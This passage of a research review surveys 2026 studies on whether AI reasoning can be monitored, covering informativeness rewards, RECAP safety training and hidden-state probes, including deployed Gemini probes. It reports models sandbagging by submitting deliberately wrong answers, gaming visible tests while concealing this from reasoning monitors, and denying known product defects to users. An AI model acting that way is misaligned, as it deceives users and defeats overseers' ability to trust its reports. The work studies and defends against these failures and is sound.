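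Bürger and colleagues' medical experiment also casts doubt on the second part, though a plan to escape from a server would be much harder to leave out of the written reasoning than a small influence on a diagnosis.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve the reasoning itself, which restraint and disclosure leave unchanged. They cite published cases where models reasoned one way and acted another. In one, a version of OpenAI's o3 worked out ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.

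Their method builds on the measure of information between reasoning and output from the team's earlier paper. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after chain $k$, and let $\ell_i$ be the length of that output. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}.$$ A chain earns a reward if its output is more likely after it than after the other chains for the same prompt.

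Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is 0. A strict early decision resembles this second case. If a model always refuses a request, no chain can be rewarded for indicating refusal, because the model refuses after every chain. A chain could be rewarded only for details that vary, such as the refusal's wording.

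Anwar and colleagues cap the rewards within each group of chains at the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also penalise the model if its outputs after a given chain drift from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model could develop a private code in which innocent sentences stand for particular outputs. The training uses no labels of good and bad behaviour and no verdicts from a monitor, so it does not reward the model for fooling a particular monitor.

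They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to keep its reasoning short. A language model scored how complete and readable the reasoning was on graduate-level science questions, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

The absolute scores are less reliable. In a separate comparison, the paper reports a score of 3.47 for the recovered model on the same questions, slightly below the 3.48 it reports for the damaged model. The two sets of scores probably come from different evaluation runs.

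The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while keeping this out of its reasoning. It cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and a monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of those. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those, still missing most of the cheating. Correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

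In the third case, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent for a fictional company. It had read invented documents that encouraged it to conceal product defects, and others that described a monitor looking for signs of concealment. Its internal notes described a fault that erased users' schedules. When asked whether there was a known fault of this kind, the model reasoned that it had to check a public register of advisories first, and answered no. After the new training, it wrote that the notes documented the problem, and answered yes.

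In the test scenarios with a defect, outright denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Without the constraint on outputs, the denials disappeared, but on the coding problems only 20.7% of solutions were correct and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest ones.

### Whether the reasoning decides more or only reports better

Anwar and colleagues tested the coding model by having the original cheating model write code from the retrained model's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 48.2% when the retrained model wrote the code. When the reasoning came from the original model, the solve rates were only 12.0% and 10.8%, depending on which model wrote the code.

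So the text accounted for nearly all of the difference. But the original model's code already depended on its reasoning in this way. The training changed which chains the model writes, but not how strongly it follows them. The test also can't show why a model writes one chain rather than another. It may have settled on an honest solution before writing the first word, then written the reasoning that leads to it.

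A second test is meant to find the points where an answer changes. The researchers cut a chain of thought after every eighth sentence and generated the rest many times from each cut, as well as from the prompt alone. They counted a stretch of text as consequential if they were at least 95% sure it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

In GPT-OSS-20B's moral judgements on Scruples, the share of chains with at least one such stretch rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue towards one answer. Neither rise is clearly distinguishable from chance. The chains also became about twice as long, which left more room for a consequential stretch, and such stretches made up a smaller share of the text than before.

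Even after the training, at least two thirds of these chains contained no passage that detectably moved the answer. With 50 runs per cut, the test would usually miss a moderate shift, such as a change from 50% to 70%. The result is still some of the more direct evidence that many moral judgements barely depend on the reasoning, and that this kind of training does little to change this.

The evidence for better reporting is stronger. In a further experiment on harmful requests, the researchers used text monitors and probes to predict from part of the reasoning whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would respond safely. On the HarmBench set of requests, balanced accuracy rose after the training from 63.8% to 74.6% for the better of two text monitors, and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe. Prediction improved at almost every position the researchers checked, from the first sentence of the reasoning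 to the last. If the training had mainly moved decisions later, the early predictions should have become harder.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The more monitorable models attended more to the prompt, and often attended less to their reasoning when producing the answer. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a model writing reasoning that describes its answer well without relying on that reasoning to reach the answer.

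A model could also satisfy the objective by simply writing its output into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their earlier paper but had not seen it happen. Even reasoning that only stated the output would be useful to a monitor if the model had already decided.

### Training models to recover from a bad start

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) first show how easily the opening of the reasoning can change whether a model responds safely. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five distilled DeepSeek models and had the other four continue from there. The average share of harmful requests that these four models handled safely fell from 58% to 37%. Openings from the safest model raised the average for the others from 44% to 64%. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same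 dependence when the model had sampled the opening itself.

The training method RECAP deliberately starts the model with bad reasoning. In half of the safety-related training prompts, the reasoning begins with 500 words from another model. This opening plans to help if the request is harmful and argues for refusal if it is harmless. The model continues from there and earns a reward only for a good final response, so it has to reverse the opening's conclusion. It is trained only on the text it adds.

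For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, after a bad opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe responses to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness score on harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

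RECAP made this model safer without making it less helpful, and the same was true of a larger Qwen model. None of the nine methods that Ri and colleagues tested did this, although they used other models and mostly other test sets. The bad openings seem to cause the improvement, because training with safe openings worked less well than training with no openings.

It is less clear that RECAP helps a model revise its own early leanings. The bad opening comes from another model, so it may conflict with what the trained model has already computed from the prompt. If the trained model leaned towards refusing and was then given 500 words that plan a helpful answer, it could recover just by going back to its first leaning. That would give the early leaning more influence.

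One of Peng and colleagues' own tests suggests this. They replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning and made the model respond immediately. The Llama model still gave a safe response 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It could not correct the reasoning in writing, so in those cases it must have disregarded it, based either on what it had computed from the prompt or on what it computed as it began to respond.

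This is good for safety but mixed for monitoring, because a monitor that read the unsafe reasoning would wrongly predict a harmful response. Anwar and colleagues' training method encourages outputs that follow from the written reasoning, so the two methods may work against each other.

Peng and colleagues also report that RECAP models stop to reconsider more often. Ri and colleagues found that most visible changes of stance had no effect on the response, so the frequency alone is weak evidence that reconsidering changes what the model does. A better test would use a probe to find requests where the trained model leans toward the wrong response before it writes any reasoning, then count how often its own reasoning reverses that leaning.

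### Reading hidden states instead

A monitor that reads hidden states doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares the two approaches on reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. The monitors had to predict from a chain of thought whether the response would be safe. Their score, F1, combines the share of safe responses a monitor finds with the share of its "safe" verdicts that are right. For a 7-billion-parameter model called s1.1, the results were:

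| Requests | Probe | Best text monitor | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 69.1 | 52.1 | 27.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 |

Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. On two distilled DeepSeek models, the probe's lead was smaller, and some text classifiers matched or beat it on a second measure, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold for separating safe from unsafe.

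The score was about 50 before the probe received any reasoning and rose steadily to 75–80 by the end. These models therefore had a real signal at the start, but a monitor that acted on it would be much less accurate than one that waited. The researchers suggest waiting for about half of the reasoning and caution that the signal may only correlate with the response.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) addresses post-hoc reasoning by training probes to detect answers that follow a hint the reasoning doesn't acknowledge. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better. Probes that work before the reasoning starts are close to what a monitor needs for early decisions, since they warn that the coming explanation may be unreliable.

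*Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, found that steering along the directions its probes had identified failed to correct errors in any of the seven models. The model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes in all but the smallest models. The paper describes a narrow use for probes in systems that have to block an answer before the first word appears. This might apply to an agent about to make a payment.

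### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already use probes on live traffic, mainly to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt and estimate whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The model computes those states anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the prompt. The best probes were about as accurate as the language model.

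The hardest problem was transfer to new situations. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a few harmful lines. Kramár and colleagues got better results by basing the score on the highest-scoring tokens. They also had a language model check only the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was unsure. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Attackers who adapted to the defence could still often get past it.

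*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a linear probe screens each exchange and a slower second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

These systems show that probes can work at scale, but Gemini's probes detect what the user wants, not what the model has decided. The two may be nearly the same when a user asks for malware, but they differ when an agent given an innocent task decides to do something harmful. To detect that decision, a probe needs examples of the model actually acting on it. A hundred labelled cases were enough to predict refusals, which are easy to produce in any number. Real sabotage is rare, though, and a probe trained on staged examples may learn to recognise signs of staging rather than sabotage.

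Access is another obstacle to probing closed models, since the outside access Davies and Bearman recommend covers raw reasoning and architecture details but not hidden states. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a probe can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. The paper cites one detector whose nearly perfect score does not guarantee that it identifies malicious content, and another whose interventions made agents less successful at their tasks.

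Finally, a probe outputs a score but no explanation. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a probe flags 90 of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of its roughly 10,000 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred would be real. To find the real ones, a reviewer would have to go back to the agent's actions, the company's records and the written reasoning.
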